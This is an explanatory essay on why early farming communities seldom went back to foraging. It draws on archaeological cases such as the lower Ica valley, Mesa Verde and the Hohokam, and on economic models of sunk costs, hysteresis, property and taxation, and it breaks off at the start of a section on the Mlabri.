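In the model, the domesticated crop disappears without people, and losing the crop leaves only 60 of the 300 people alive. Losing the tended wild plant would have left 100 of 240 people. Angourakis and colleagues built the model to explore ideas and did not fit it to evidence from any place, so it does not show how large these effects really were.

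A community going back to foraging could not rely on its old wheat fields to keep producing wheat as a wild stand would. Some spilled grain would sprout, but other plants would soon crowd it out. Wild relatives of the crop might still grow nearby, if ploughing and grazing had not destroyed them.

Many domesticated animals are less dependent on people. Pigs and goats often do well after escaping, and Greenspoon and colleagues include the feral pigs of Australia and North America in their total of about 30 million wild boar. A village that let its pigs go might have been able to hunt their descendants.

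### The lower Ica valley

Clearing the land seems to have ended farming in part of a valley on the south coast of Peru. In *Two millennia of changes in human ecology*, Beresford-Jones, Whaley and colleagues studied food remains from 46 deposits in six ancient rubbish heaps in the lower Ica valley, where the desert is so dry that plant remains survive very well. The deposits date from about 750 BC to AD 900.

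At first, people lived mainly on wild food. EarthSky's summary of the study lists land snails, along with sea urchins and mussels brought from the Pacific coast, eight hours' journey away. By the last century BC, people were also growing pumpkins, manioc and maize. A few hundred years later, they had irrigated fields with many crops, including beans, peanuts and chillies. By about AD 900, the heaps again contained seafood, snails and wild plants, but no domesticated crops.

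Beresford-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the loss of woodland along the river. The main tree was the huarango, which can live for more than 1,000 years. Its roots held the floodplain together, and it added nitrogen to the soil. Over many generations, farmers cleared the trees to make room for crops. Heavy El Niño floods then cut into the bare ground and left irrigation canals too high above the river to fill. Winds that are among the strongest and most persistent in the world stripped the exposed soil.

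The plant remains fit this sequence. Later deposits contain more grasses and more weeds of disturbed ground. Seeds of the indigo shrub, which grows in the shade beside water, are common at sites from about AD 100 to 400 and missing from later ones. Beresford-Jones, writing for the British Academy, describes gradual clearance that eventually crossed an ecological threshold. Until then, each new field had added food, so farmers may have had little warning.

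The loss of farmland in the lower Ica could not be undone. This is the opposite of a lock-in, and Weisdorf's model helps explain the difference. In the model's worked case, a community small enough to live on wild food has no reason to plant if farming is at most half as productive as foraging. This threshold stays the same however poor the land becomes. Environmental damage therefore makes farming harder to leave if it reduces wild food more than crops, but can end farming if it ruins the fields and spares the wild food.

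The first kind of damage can have a large effect. If clearing the land halved the productivity of foraging in that example, wild food would support 25 people instead of 100, because each hour of foraging would bring in less and fewer hours would be worth the effort. But in the lower Ica, much of the wild food came from the sea and fog-watered meadows, which clearing the floodplain did not destroy.

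People there may not have given up crops altogether. Cadwallader, Beresford-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Doubts about How the Middle Horizon Collapsed (ca. A.D. 1000)*, describe a looted cemetery from roughly this later period with maize, enormous quantities of raw cotton and the remains of camelids (the llama family). They also think people probably went on living in these basins between AD 1000 and 1250, when archaeologists had suspected that the population collapsed. The maize and cotton could have come from fields near larger settlements upstream. The rubbish heaps are good evidence that some households returned to gathering, but weak evidence that the whole valley did, and we can't tell from them how many people had left or died by then.

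### Abandoned fields and open country

In wetter places, woodland can return by itself. Shackleton and colleagues compared aerial photographs of part of South Africa's Eastern Cape in *Deagrarianisation and Forest Revegetation in a Biodiversity Hotspot on the Wild Coast* (2013). Between 1961 and 2009, fields shrank from 12.5 to 2.7 per cent of the land, while woodland grew from 13.9 to 28.8 per cent, spreading into grassland as well as old fields.

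The team then counted trees and shrubs in 200-square-metre plots in fields abandoned at different times and in forest that people had never cleared.

| Last farmed | Woody species per plot | Cross-section of stems (square metres per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 4 | 2 |
| 1980s | 7 | 4 |
| 1970s | 13 | 14 |
| 1960s | 18 | 16 |
| 1950s | 22 | 18 |
| 1940s | 20 | 19 |
| Never cleared | 26 | 52 |

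After about 65 years, the old fields had most of the forest's variety but little more than a third of its wood. Lantana, an invasive shrub, made up about 17 per cent of the woody plants in the oldest fields, compared with 3 per cent in the forest, and several common forest species had hardly returned.

Recovery may be slower elsewhere. The three oldest plots were on average only 6 metres from standing forest, so seeds didn't have far to travel. They were also on steeper ground than the most recently abandoned fields, and people may have farmed them less intensively. Shackleton and colleagues note that old fields can stay degraded if the soil is too damaged or few seeds arrive.

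In the early 1990s, government support for livestock fell, households on the Wild Coast had fewer animals to pull ploughs, and many stopped planting. They bought food with wages, pensions and welfare grants instead of becoming foragers. The district had about 53 people per square kilometre, almost 280 times the average density that Galbraith's team simulated for regions where people lived mainly by gathering. Most people interviewed disliked the spreading woods, partly because they feared that wild animals would damage crops and hurt people.

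Dense forest is not always the best place to forage, because much of its growth is in trunks and high leaves, out of reach of people and deer. Berries and hazelnuts grow better in sunlight, and many game animals feed along woodland edges. The ArchaeoGLOBE Project notes that foragers often burned vegetation to improve hunting and gathering. A few small fields in a large forest could have had a similar effect, particularly after people abandoned some of them. Beyer and Manica find that a relatively large share of grassland species gained range from human land use. So early farming may have increased the supply of some wild foods before more extensive clearing reduced it.

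### Decades, centuries and never

Some game populations can recover within a human lifetime or two if enough animals survive to breed. Greenspoon and colleagues report that white-tailed deer in North America have recovered over the past century to numbers similar to those before European colonisation. Other mammals may not return until long after the trees do. *Long-lasting effects of historical land use on the current distribution of mammals* describes how once-disturbed land can hold fewer species than undisturbed land because animals are slow to recolonise it.

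Lost soil takes far longer to replace. Rock typically weathers into new soil at no more than about a tenth of a millimetre a year, so 20 cm would take at least 2,000 years. River terraces in the lower Ica that were productive until at least AD 550 are still barren. An extinct species never returns, although its loss matters less to foragers if another species can supply similar food.

These changes would have hindered a sudden return to foraging more than a gradual one. In the earlier example, a district of 1,000 people with wild food for 500 could shrink to that number in 69 years. That is about as long as the oldest Wild Coast fields had been recovering, so woodland could grow back as people gave up their fields. A community that stopped farming suddenly would have to live off the land as farming had left it. If erosion had permanently reduced the district's wild food to enough for 300,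 shrinking to that number at the same rate would take 120 years.

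## Investment in fields, herds and buildings

Farming reduced the wild food on much of the land, but it also left farmers with rich soil, ditches, herds and solid houses, which most foragers did without. These were a community's fixed capital, meaning long-lived productive assets that people cannot easily move or put to another use. A family that went back to foraging would lose most of the future returns from its work on them.

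### What farmers built

The lifespans below are rough, since they vary with climate and materials.

| Asset | How long it lasts | Upkeep | Can people take it with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared plot | A few years if neglected | Weeding and cutting back regrowth | No |
| Manured soil | Several years after the last dung | More dung | No |
| Terrace | Centuries, with repairs | Rebuilding walls after heavy rain | No |
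| Ditch or canal | Generations, with regular clearing | Digging out silt and mending banks | No |
| Breeding herd | As long as enough animals breed | Pasture, fodder and guarding | Yes |
| House | Decades | Mending roofs and walls | At most some timbers |
| Granary | Decades | Keeping out damp and rodents | Only the grain they can carry |

A full granary is of limited use to people on the move. Someone carrying 25 kg of grain has food for about five weeks.

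Farmers can take a herd with them when they move, but to become foragers they would have to eat the animals, trade them or let them go. Replacing the herd would be slow. Four cattle increasing by 10 per cent a year would take about 21 years to become 30. Herds also need feeding, and *Diverse prehistoric cattle husbandry strategies in the forests of Central Europe* finds that in some regions the first farmers relied heavily on woodland for grazing and seasonal fodder, which would have made their cattle more fertile and increased their milk.

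### Manured fields in Neolithic Europe

In *Crop manuring and intensive land management by Europe's first farmers*, Bogaard, Fraser and colleagues (2013) found evidence that these farmers kept more permanent fields than scholars had thought. The earlier view was that they moved around, burning patches of forest to make temporary fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Manure used by Europe's first farmers 8,000 years ago*. Such farmers would have had little to lose by abandoning a field. The team analysed 124 samples of barley, wheat, lentils and peas, about 2,500 grains and seeds, from 13 sites in countries from Greece to Britain. The crops had charred in houses that burned down between nearly 6000 and 2400 BC.

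Dung is rich in nitrogen-15, a heavier form of nitrogen that crops take up from the soil. The team compared the ancient cereals with grain from long-running agricultural experiments and concluded that Neolithic farmers had manured their fields. At the heaviest of the three manuring levels used in such comparisons, a hectare gets at least 35 tonnes of manure. A person carrying 25 kg at a time would need 1,400 trips to deliver that.

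Manure breaks down slowly and feeds crops for many years, so farmers get much of the benefit long after they spread it. Manuring also takes several years to change the nitrogen in crops, which suggests farmers kept using the same plots. They seem to have saved manure for the crops that gained most from it and given hardier ones little or none.

Things other than manure also raise nitrogen-15, and 13 sites spread over more than 3,000 years cannot show how common manuring was. But Bogaard and colleagues probably understated the evidence for it. They subtracted 1 part per thousand to allow for charring, and later research suggests that about 0.3 would have been enough, so some fields may have received more manure than they estimated.

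Some farmers worked more land with less labour on each hectare, instead of putting ever more work into each field. Heavy manuring, thorough tillage and hand-weeding raise a plot's yield but limit how much land a household can manage, as *Combining functional weed ecology and crop stable isotope ratios* explains. *Urban form and scale shaped the agroecology of early 'cities'* finds that in northern Mesopotamia and the Aegean, cereals from larger settlements had probably received less manure. A small village could therefore have invested more in each hectare than a city did.

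### Worth keeping but not worth building

Suppose a plot yields 100 units of food a year after upkeep, and clearing the trees, digging out stones and enriching the soil takes work worth 300 units. Averaged over ten years, that work comes to 30 units a year for the family that does it.

If Y is the yearly yield after upkeep, C the yearly cost of building and F what the same family could get by foraging, then

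build if F < Y − C, or F < 70

leave if F > Y, or F > 100

The work of building a plot affects only the decision to start farming, because a family can't get that work back by leaving. When foraging yields 85, a family does better to forage unless it already has a plot. If a drought had cut the foraging yield to 60, a family without a plot would have built one, and it would have kept farming when foraging recovered to 85.

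This is hysteresis, and it can happen even when people reason correctly. Weisdorf's model also includes a fixed cost of farming, but people bear it every season and avoid it as soon as they stop, so it gives them no reason to keep farming. The cost of building a plot, however, comes only once, at the start. Modern investments can work the same way, as when a company keeps running a data center that it would not build today.

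Uncertainty widens the gap. If foraging yields 105 this year but might fall back to 60, a careful family may keep farming, because an abandoned plot soon becomes overgrown and the family would have to prepare another if it returned. Scheffer and Westley (2007) argue more generally in *The Evolutionary Basis of Rigidity* that locking into one pattern of behaviour usually serves a purpose, though it slows adjustment to new situations. Here the purpose would be to avoid preparing a new plot after every brief run of good foraging.

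The gap shrinks if a family can recover some of its investment. If the family could trade its plot for goods worth 20 units a year, it would leave once foraging yielded more than 80 units. The trade would depend on somebody recognising the family's claim to the land.

The same gap can keep people foraging. Once the family has left and the plot has gone back to scrub, farming is worth taking up again only if wild food falls below 70. Fixed capital therefore makes farming harder to leave but does little to bring people back after some years away.

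### Staying because of what is already spent

A family might stay even when it expects foraging to yield 110 every year from now on, because leaving would mean all its work had been for nothing. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes a similar effect in pigeons. The birds learned that it took 30 pecks to get food when a light was green but only 10 when it was red. After about 10 pecks at the green light, they could make the remaining 20 or switch to red and make 10, and they generally stayed with green.

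Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer, in *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse* (2003), suggest that this tendency kept people in costly settlements while the resources around them ran down. They combine it with a model of a village that uses a renewable resource. Baller, of Arizona State University, gives the resource part of the model, which has no sunk-cost effect in it:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − cHR/(R + h) + i

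R is the amount of the resource, K its maximum, g its growth rate and H the number of villagers. Each villager uses at most c, and half that amount when R equals h. The last term, i, is the amount that arrives from elsewhere.

If nothing arrives from elsewhere, the resource holds steady when

H = (g/c)(1 − R/K)(R + h)

If h is a tenth of K, the resource can support at most about 0.30gK/c villagers, and it collapses if there are more. Once nearly exhausted, it recovers only if the number of villagers falls below 0.10gK/c. If that lower limit is 100 people, the resource collapses when the village grows past about 300, and two-thirds of the villagers would have to leave before it grew back. A few families leaving in time could have prevented the collapse, so reluctance to leave can do a lot of damage.

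Archaeological evidence for the effect comes from Pueblo farmers around Mesa Verde, in what is now the south-western United States. When resources ran short, people gave up villages later than hamlets, and Janssen and colleagues propose that they were reluctant to abandon the larger investment. *Overexploitation of Renewable Resources by Ancient Societies* adds that overexploitation seems more common in societies that built larger structures. But such societies probably also had more people, who would have used more resources even without this reluctance.

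The villages may have lasted longer because they were better places to live. Hundreds of people began building Sand Canyon Pueblo in the mid-1200s, and the Crow Canyon Archaeological Center describes a massive wall around much of the village that could have served for defence. Many of the residents had probably moved in from scattered farmsteads nearby. So some small settlements emptied because people moved to the villages, a reason unrelated to sunk costs.

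The wall and the village's large public buildings did not keep people there for long. About 10,000 people lived in one well-studied part of the Mesa Verde region in 1260, but by 1280 it was virtually empty (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008, *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*). Many probably went to the northern Rio Grande, where they built new villages and continued to farm. Like most other evidence for the sunk-cost effect in this region, their departure is only evidence about leaving a settlement, not about giving up farming.

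### Telling a good reason from a bad one

In principle, a sunk-cost effect could be detected by comparing two families with identical plots, one that built its plot and one that took over an abandoned one. If both care only about future harvests, they will leave at the same point, so if the builders stay longer, their past effort is probably influencing them. Archaeologists can rarely make this comparison, because they would need to know what each family thought it could get elsewhere.

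They can look at what people built as conditions worsened. In the plot example, a family that could get 85 by foraging would maintain its plot but not build a second one. If people kept building on land where it was no longer worth the work, that would suggest a sunk-cost effect. Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021), in *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, proposed a similar test for Mesa Verde, comparing tree-ring dates from building timber with estimates of population and of the area where maize would grow. Estimating population matters because newcomers need houses even when harvests are poor. Defensive walls would still complicate the test, because people might sensibly build them in a bad year.

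A broader study of Pueblo building dates, *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021), offers only indirect support. It used yearly counts of felled trees over eight centuries. Before four of five major changes in Pueblo life, the number felled in one year became a better predictor of the number felled in the next. In many systems, this pattern means recovery from shocks is slowing. The probability of getting these trends by chance was about 0.4 per cent.

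Scheffer and colleagues think the changes were probably overdue, because people were attached to the buildings, improved land and rituals they had invested so much in. But they measured tree-felling, and the slowdown could equally reflect growing violence, inequality or shortages. They also found little evidence that people were repeating what they did the year before out of habit. In most periods, building seems to have followed the conditions for maize more closely over time, although the link was statistically significant in only one.

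### Canals that could not move

The Hohokam of southern Arizona built one of the largest irrigation systems in ancient North America. Their canals in the Phoenix Basin watered more than 6,500 hectares, and 20,000 to 30,000 people lived there at the system's height. Nine natural reefs in the lower Salt River raised the water enough to feed canals, and the Hohokam used all nine, so they could not have rebuilt the system somewhere else.

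Skeletons from Pueblo Grande, a large site in the basin, show anaemia, bone loss and short lives. Hegmon and colleagues conclude that people stayed for generations in these conditions, until the canals and the society around them collapsed by about AD 1450. In the Mimbres region of New Mexico, by contrast, many villagers moved to small hamlets in the 1100s and stayed in the area, with no clear sign of widespread illness.

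Hegmon and colleagues scored the Hohokam, Mimbres and Mesa Verde societies on how rigid they were and how severely they changed. The Hohokam scored highest on both scales and the Mimbres lowest. Three cases are at best weak evidence that more rigid societies change more severely, and the rigidity score covers settlement size, social hierarchy and uniformity, but not how much work people had put into their land.

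Hegmon and colleagues mention sunk costs as one possible reason why the Hohokam stayed, but there were good reasons too. The trading network that once gave them contacts across southern Arizona had broken up, so they may have had nowhere to go. A hungry farmer also can't easily risk something new, even if it would yield more on average, because one failed harvest could be fatal. In the plot example, the canals might have been yielding only 50 by then, but a family whose best alternative was 40 would still have been right to stay.

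### From shifting plots to terraces

The strength of this ratchet depends on the kind of farming. Shifting cultivators clear and burn a patch of forest, plant it for a few years, then let it rest while they clear another. Farmers with terraces or canals put far more work into land they expect to use for generations. The numbers here are invented, and the manured plot from the earlier example is in the middle.

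| | Shifting plot | Manured plot | Terraced or irrigated plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly yield after upkeep | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Work to build it, in units of food | 20 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Years over which the family spreads the cost | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Yearly cost of building | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Build if foraging yields less than | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave if foraging yields more than | 80 | 100 | 120 |

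All three plots are worth building under the same conditions, but the terrace is much harder to give up. The gap for the shifting plot also lasts only two years, because the soil is then exhausted and the family has to decide again whether clearing another patch is worth the work. If foraging yields 75 by then, the family can stop farming without losing anything. The other families face that choice again only if their plots are neglected or destroyed.

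Terraces and canals could fail quickly without upkeep. Communities had to share much of this work, so departures left more of it to those who stayed. If a canal needs 1,000 days of clearing a year, 100 households must each give 10 days, but 50 would each have to give 20. A flood could do as much damage in a day as years of neglect. In the lower Ica valley, once floods had left the canals dry, the work already put into them was no longer a good reason to stay.

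Where fields survived, they could keep people farming even after the population had fallen enough to live on wild food. Suppose a village has 100 families, and half the plots yield 110 units of food while the other half yield 90. If disease kills half the families, the survivors can take over the 50 best plots without building anything. Foraging would then have to yield more than 110 units for them to switch, although each of them would also have more wild food available. Shifting cultivators would gain very little from their neighbours' plots, because most would be exhausted within a couple of years.

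## Property, stored food and authority

Families who took over abandoned plots could keep them only if nobody else had a claim to them. Farmers usually claimed fields, animals and, above all, the grain that had to last until the next harvest. These claims gave families a reason to stay, and in time they gave some people the power to keep others from leaving.

### Immediate and delayed returns

In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn divided economies by how soon people eat the food they work for. In an immediate-return economy, people eat most of what they hunt and gather within a few days, and they use simple tools that anyone can replace. The Hadza of Tanzania were his main example. In a delayed-return economy, people work now for food they will own and eat months or years later. All farming is delayed-return, and so is foraging that depends on boats, large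 nets, fish weirs or stored food.

The distinction affects how easily people can leave. A Hadza who disliked a bossy campmate could walk to another camp and lose almost nothing, whereas a farmer who left in early summer lost the year's harvest.

Alain Testart made a related argument the same year in *The Significance of Food Storage among Hunter-Gatherers*. Foragers who stored large seasonal harvests tended to have permanent settlements, dense populations and marked differences in wealth, much as farmers did. So he divided societies mainly by whether they stored food on a large scale, rather than by whether they grew crops.

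Long before Europeans arrived, Native Californians owned stored food, fishing gear, ocean-going boats and bead money, though they did not farm. Bowles and Choi's 2018 lecture slides, *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, quote the archaeologist Robert Bettinger's view that storage could develop there only once people accepted that harvested food belonged to a person or family. The slides also mention privately held fishing sites on the Columbia River.

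Farmers could therefore give up their crops without giving up property. A village that moved to a good salmon river could have kept its ownership rules and filled its stores with dried fish. Property was a much bigger obstacle to giving up farming where the only wild food was scattered and mobile, because foragers in such places usually depended on sharing.

### Three-fifths as much food per hour

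Early farming seems to have taken more work than foraging to produce the same amount of food, so property may help explain why people kept farming. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared records of people growing cereals with hand tools and records of five foraging populations. He counted the work of both getting and processing food, and allowed for seed and storage losses. Cultivation returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foraging 1,662, a ratio of 0.63. Adjusting for the risk of relying on a few crops and for the wait between work and food lowered the ratio to 0.58 or 0.59. At the unadjusted rates, someone who needed 2,480 kilocalories a day would have to farm for about 2.4 hours or forage for about 1.5.

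The evidence comes from recent farmers and foragers, and most of the known biases favor farming. Recent farmers had metal tools, and thousands of years of selection had improved their crops. Bowles also thinks recent foragers lived on poorer land than ancient ones, although Cunningham and colleagues found little sign of that. The weakest part of the comparison is the foraging average, which is based on five populations that differed widely.

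Separate estimates cited by Bowles and Bogaard (2023) in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?* support the same conclusion: 677 kilocalories per hour for cultivating wild grasses, compared with 1,088 for just harvesting them.

If a whole farming district had gone back to foraging, crowding would have lowered the returns, but a few families should have done well. Bowles points out that people who already farm for most of their living gather only the best wild foods, so an extra hour of foraging should yield a lot. He finds it hard to explain by productivity alone why foraging shrank to almost nothing.

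An account by the economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed faces the same difficulty. They argue that a cold, dry spell crowded people into a few good places and pushed them into cultivation. Bowles and Bogaard object that these people would have gone back to foraging once the climate improved and they could spread out again. Dow and Reed answer that farming had become more productive by then. Bowles and Bogaard doubt that it could have improved so much in a few centuries, since even thousands of years later, farming with hand tools seems to have been less productive than foraging.

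### Food that people can fence and guard

Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi think the early advantage of farming lay in ownership. A hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed in a year. Foragers thought to resemble those of the late Ice Age used about 6,000 hectares for the same number of people. A family can mark and guard a field or a pen of goats, but not deer spread over 6,000 hectares.

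Farming also needs ownership more than foraging does. A farmer puts in seed and months of work before there is anything to eat, and loses both if someone else takes the crop. Few people will plant unless others respect their claim to the harvest, but claims to food are hard to establish until people have food worth guarding.

About half a century ago, two Batek men in Malaysia planted some rice in their group's territory. Other Batek harvested it. The two men felt bound to share the rice with everyone, as they would have shared any large quantity of food, and they gave up farming.

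Bowles and Choi think some settled foragers already owned their houses and stored food, and extended the same rules to crops. In Bowles's account, as WWNO (2013) reports it, when game became scarce these groups stayed in the villages they had built rather than return to a nomadic life, and private property helped them keep farming through its early failures.

### One sharing household among owners

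Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, turned this argument into a game. Each person either forages or farms, then meets another member of the group, and the two settle who gets the food that each has brought. There are two strategies:

- Sharers, whom Bowles and Choi call Civics, split all food equally with other sharers, and fight anyone known for refusing to share.
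- Owners, whom they call Bourgeois, keep what they produced and fight to defend it. They leave other people's food alone unless it is unclear whose it is.

When two people fight, each is equally likely to win the food, and the loser also bears a cost, such as an injury.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that foraging yields 100 units of food. Farming yields 120, but 30 must be replanted as seed, leaving 90, slightly less than foraging. Losing a fight is as bad as losing 150 units. Owners dispute half of all claims to wild food, because it is often unclear who found or killed it, but only one in ten claims to crops. Under the rules of the game, households would end up with the following on average:

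| What the household does | What everyone else does | Units of food, less the cost of fights |
|---|---|---|
| Shares wild food | Share wild food | 100 |
| Owns its crops | Own their crops | 75 |
| Grows crops but insists on sharing | Own their crops | 61.5 |
| Owns the wild food it finds | Own their crops | 36 |
| Forages and insists on sharing | Own their crops | 22.5 |

Everyone would be better off in a community of foragers who share, but a household that starts foraging and sharing while its neighbours still own property loses more than two-thirds of its livelihood. Most of the loss comes from relying on food that the neighbours feel free to dispute, and the rest comes from fighting the neighbours over the harvests they own.

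The household could avoid the fights by giving way. An earlier version of the model, from 2013, includes people who offer half their food to anyone and surrender all of it if challenged. With the same numbers, such a household would end up with 25 units, hardly more than before, because it gives away food on good days and gets none back on bad days.

### How many would have to change together

Both ways of life are stable once nearly everyone follows them. Which one a mixed community moves towards depends on how many owners it has. Owning pays better than sharing if the proportion of owners is above

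β* = [V(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

V is the amount of food at stake, c is the harm from losing a fight, and μ is the chance that an owner disputes someone's claim. For the farmers in the example, β* is 0.91, so if more than 9 households in 100 began to insist on sharing, the rest would do better to share too, and ownership would break down. People would still be better off farming than foraging until owners had fallen to about 34 per cent of the community, and then they would go back to wild food.

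Bowles and Choi use their equations to explain how farming began, but the equations also have implications for leaving it. β* is always more than a half, so establishing ownership takes a majority, while a determined minority can undo it. As long as losing a fight does more harm than the food is worth, β* is also less than one, so ownership can last once nearly everyone respects it. It is hard for one household to overturn alone and much easier for a group acting together. The group has to be larger when challenging an owner is more dangerous. If losing a fight did 600 units of harm instead of 150, 36 households in 100 would have to change together.

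The model also allows for false starts, in which farming begins before enough people respect property, owners dwindle, and the new farmers return to foraging. Besides the Batek, Bowles and Choi suggest as an example the Natufians, who lived in the Levant about 15,000 to 13,000 years ago and may briefly have cultivated wild cereals. They also list Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old site in Israel, but Bowles and Bogaard report that the weeds found there match those of untilled wild stands, so its inhabitants may never have farmed.

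### What the simulations and surveys support

The 2013 version was a computer simulation that also included a changing climate and conflict between groups. The blog post *agriculture and property* (2013) quotes the paper's finding that a transition to farming and private property happened "in only 31 of 1,000 metapopulations", or collections of interacting groups. These transitions were slow and sometimes halting, and people mixed farming with foraging for very long periods.

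A British team later repeated the work with a million runs (Packham 2015, *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture*). They found that farming emerged most readily where groups were small but not too small, people respected property in crops, and few people experimented with different ways of behaving. Higher productivity helped but was not essential. If people experimented a lot, the proportion of farmers levelled off at around half, because individuals kept switching in and out of farming. The reluctance to experiment that helped farming become established would presumably also have kept farmers from trying to go back, though the team studied how farming emerged, not how often established farmers gave it up.

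Bowles and Choi find support for two stable states in a survey of 870 small-scale societies. About 46 per cent of the societies got either at most 15 per cent or at least 85 per cent of their food from farming, while about 21 per cent got between 35 and 65 per cent. The extremes are more common than the middle, but a fifth of the societies surveyed is a large share for a state that the simplest version of the model treats as temporary.

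One explanation is that people could follow different rules for different foods. At Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in Anatolia about 9,000 years ago, households stored farmed food where others could not easily reach it, but displayed the results of successful hunts in more public spaces. Bowles and Choi accept that a community with two sets of rules might have lasted indefinitely. A family in such a community could have hunted more and farmed less without breaking any rule, so property would have done little to prevent that change.

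Freeman also doubts that farming spread because it was more productive. He proposes that farming eased the tension between each family's wish to control its own food and the group's need to cooperate, and that people kept foraging where foraging eased that tension better. If he is right, property would encourage people to keep farming in some places and to leave it in others.

### Inheritance and debt

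Inheritance could keep a family on its land after the person who cleared it had died. In the earlier example, a plot yielded 100 units a year and building it took work equivalent to 30, so a family that could get 85 by foraging would keep an existing plot but not build a new one. An heir received a plot that was already built, and so had reason to keep farming it. If plots had gone back to scrub whenever their makers died, each generation would have had to decide whether to build a new one, and would have foraged instead.

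The effect depends on who inherits. If one child took the whole plot, the others would have to clear their own land, and at 85 units they would do better to forage. They would be the most likely to leave. *The economics of early inequality* describes how elites later came to control access to land and pass on their privileges. Where this happened, many families had no plot of their own to lose and depended instead on a landholder, who had his own reasons to want them to stay.

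Debt could tie people to farming even when their farms barely fed them. In Mesopotamia around 1750 BC, under King Hammurabi, lenders commonly charged one-third interest on barley loans. A family that borrowed 300 litres to get through a bad winter owed 400 after the harvest. If it paid nothing for three years and the lender kept adding interest at the same rate, it owed about 710. Debtors could hand over a wife, a son or a daughter to work for the lender, and Hammurabi's laws limited that service to three years. A man whose daughter was working off a loan in town could not leave for the marshes with his whole family.

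But heavy debt also gave farmers good reason to run away. Mesopotamian kings repeatedly cancelled debts, probably in part to keep farmers paying taxes and serving in the army.

### Grain, tax and flight

Taxes made farming less attractive, so on their own they would have pushed people to leave. If a ruler takes a fifth of the 100-unit harvest from the same plot, the family keeps 80 units and would do better to forage for 85. But if one runaway family in ten is caught and loses everything, leaving yields only 76.5 units on average, so the family stays. The tax is sustainable because the ruler can catch people who leave, which requires spending some of the grain on guards.

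In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott collected evidence that early states constantly lost subjects, who fled taxes, forced labour, war and epidemics. He argues that these states needed people more than land, and that some walls were meant to keep farmers in as well as raiders out. Hammurabi's laws set the death penalty for sheltering a runaway slave and offered two shekels of silver for returning one. These laws are good evidence that slaves fled and were recaptured, but free farmers may have found it easier to leave.

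Scott's evidence is fuller for Southeast Asia, the subject of *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). Lowland kingdoms there raided one another for captives and settled them around the capital to grow rice. Siamese officials tattooed commoners to show whose subjects they were. Many people still escaped to the hills, although historians such as Victor Lieberman doubt that flight explains as much about hill societies as Scott claims.

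Most of those who reached the hills kept farming. They cleared temporary plots in the forest and grew roots and other crops that a tax collector would have trouble finding. Scott offers strong evidence about people leaving states, but rather little about people giving up farming, which was a separate step.

The choice of crop mattered because some crops are much easier to seize than others. Cereals ripen together and above ground, and farmers have to harvest them within a few weeks and store them for the year. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest can measure the grain and take it away. Cassava is harder to seize because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, rots within days of being dug up, and is heavy for the food it contains.

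Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that this difference, more than the fertility of the land, explains where states arose. They found that societies tended to have more layers of political authority where the land was better suited to cereals than to roots and tubers. Once they accounted for that advantage, the land's overall productivity made little difference. People in the Andes overcame the difference between tubers and cereals by freeze-drying potatoes, which made them as easy to store as grain.

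Their argument implies a limit on what rulers could take. If grain yields 100 units and roots 80, a grain tax of more than 20 makes it worth switching to roots. Where roots grow badly, farmers can only pay, move beyond the ruler's reach or live on wild food. So grain states could tax most heavily where their subjects had the fewest other crops. Bowles and Choi note that many later states also forced mobile people to settle and made root growers plant cereals, which would have kept such alternatives from developing.

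### Farming without rulers

Coercion by rulers cannot explain why the first farmers kept farming, because they farmed for thousands of years before anyone had soldiers to force them to. Bowles and Bogaard estimate that in regions that had both, the first state appeared on average 4,800 years after the first farming. Even chiefdoms, whose leaders had less power to coerce, appeared on average 3,100 years after farming began. In highland New Guinea and the eastern United States, no state appeared until Europeans colonised them.

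There was little sign of a wealthy class for much of that time either. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* found no marked differences in house size during the first 2,000 years of farming, in a global sample or in regional case studies. House size is an imperfect measure of wealth and does not show who owed what to whom. But the finding makes it unlikely that debt and inherited privilege were the main reasons early farmers kept farming.

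Ownership enforced by neighbours fits the early period better, because it needs no ruler. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* points out that members of close-knit communities can hold one another to agreements through reputation alone, and that state-backed punishment became widespread only about 5,000 years ago. Such communities did not need full private property in land. In many farming societies, the village or lineage held the land and each family had a secure right only to what it grew, which was enough to make planting worthwhile. A family that left and later came back might also have lost its right to a plot.

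Even where states did arise, farming regularly outlived them. The Classic Maya cities of the southern lowlands lost their kings and most of their people in the ninth and tenth centuries AD, but those who remained, and Maya communities elsewhere, went on growing maize. In Mesopotamia, one dynasty after another fell without rural people turning to foraging. If coercion had been the main reason people farmed, many should have left to live on wild food after each collapse. Some probably did. The others may have stayed because there was too little wild food nearby for so many people, or because they preferred farming now that they could keep the harvest.

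## Societies that did give up farming

Some farming communities, or their descendants, came to live mainly on wild food. Each of the supposed barriers to giving up farming must have been missing there or too weak to keep people farming. A convincing case needs evidence that the ancestors farmed and that the descendants mostly did not. It is usually harder to show that the ancestors farmed, since foragers who live beside farmers may come from a group that never did.

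### The Mlabri

The Mlabri, who number only a few hundred, lived until recently by hunting and gathering in the mountain forests of northern Thailand and western Laos. The other peoples of these hills farm. The Mlabri built shelters of bamboo and banana leaves, moved on after a few days when the leaves turned yellow, and bartered with villagers.

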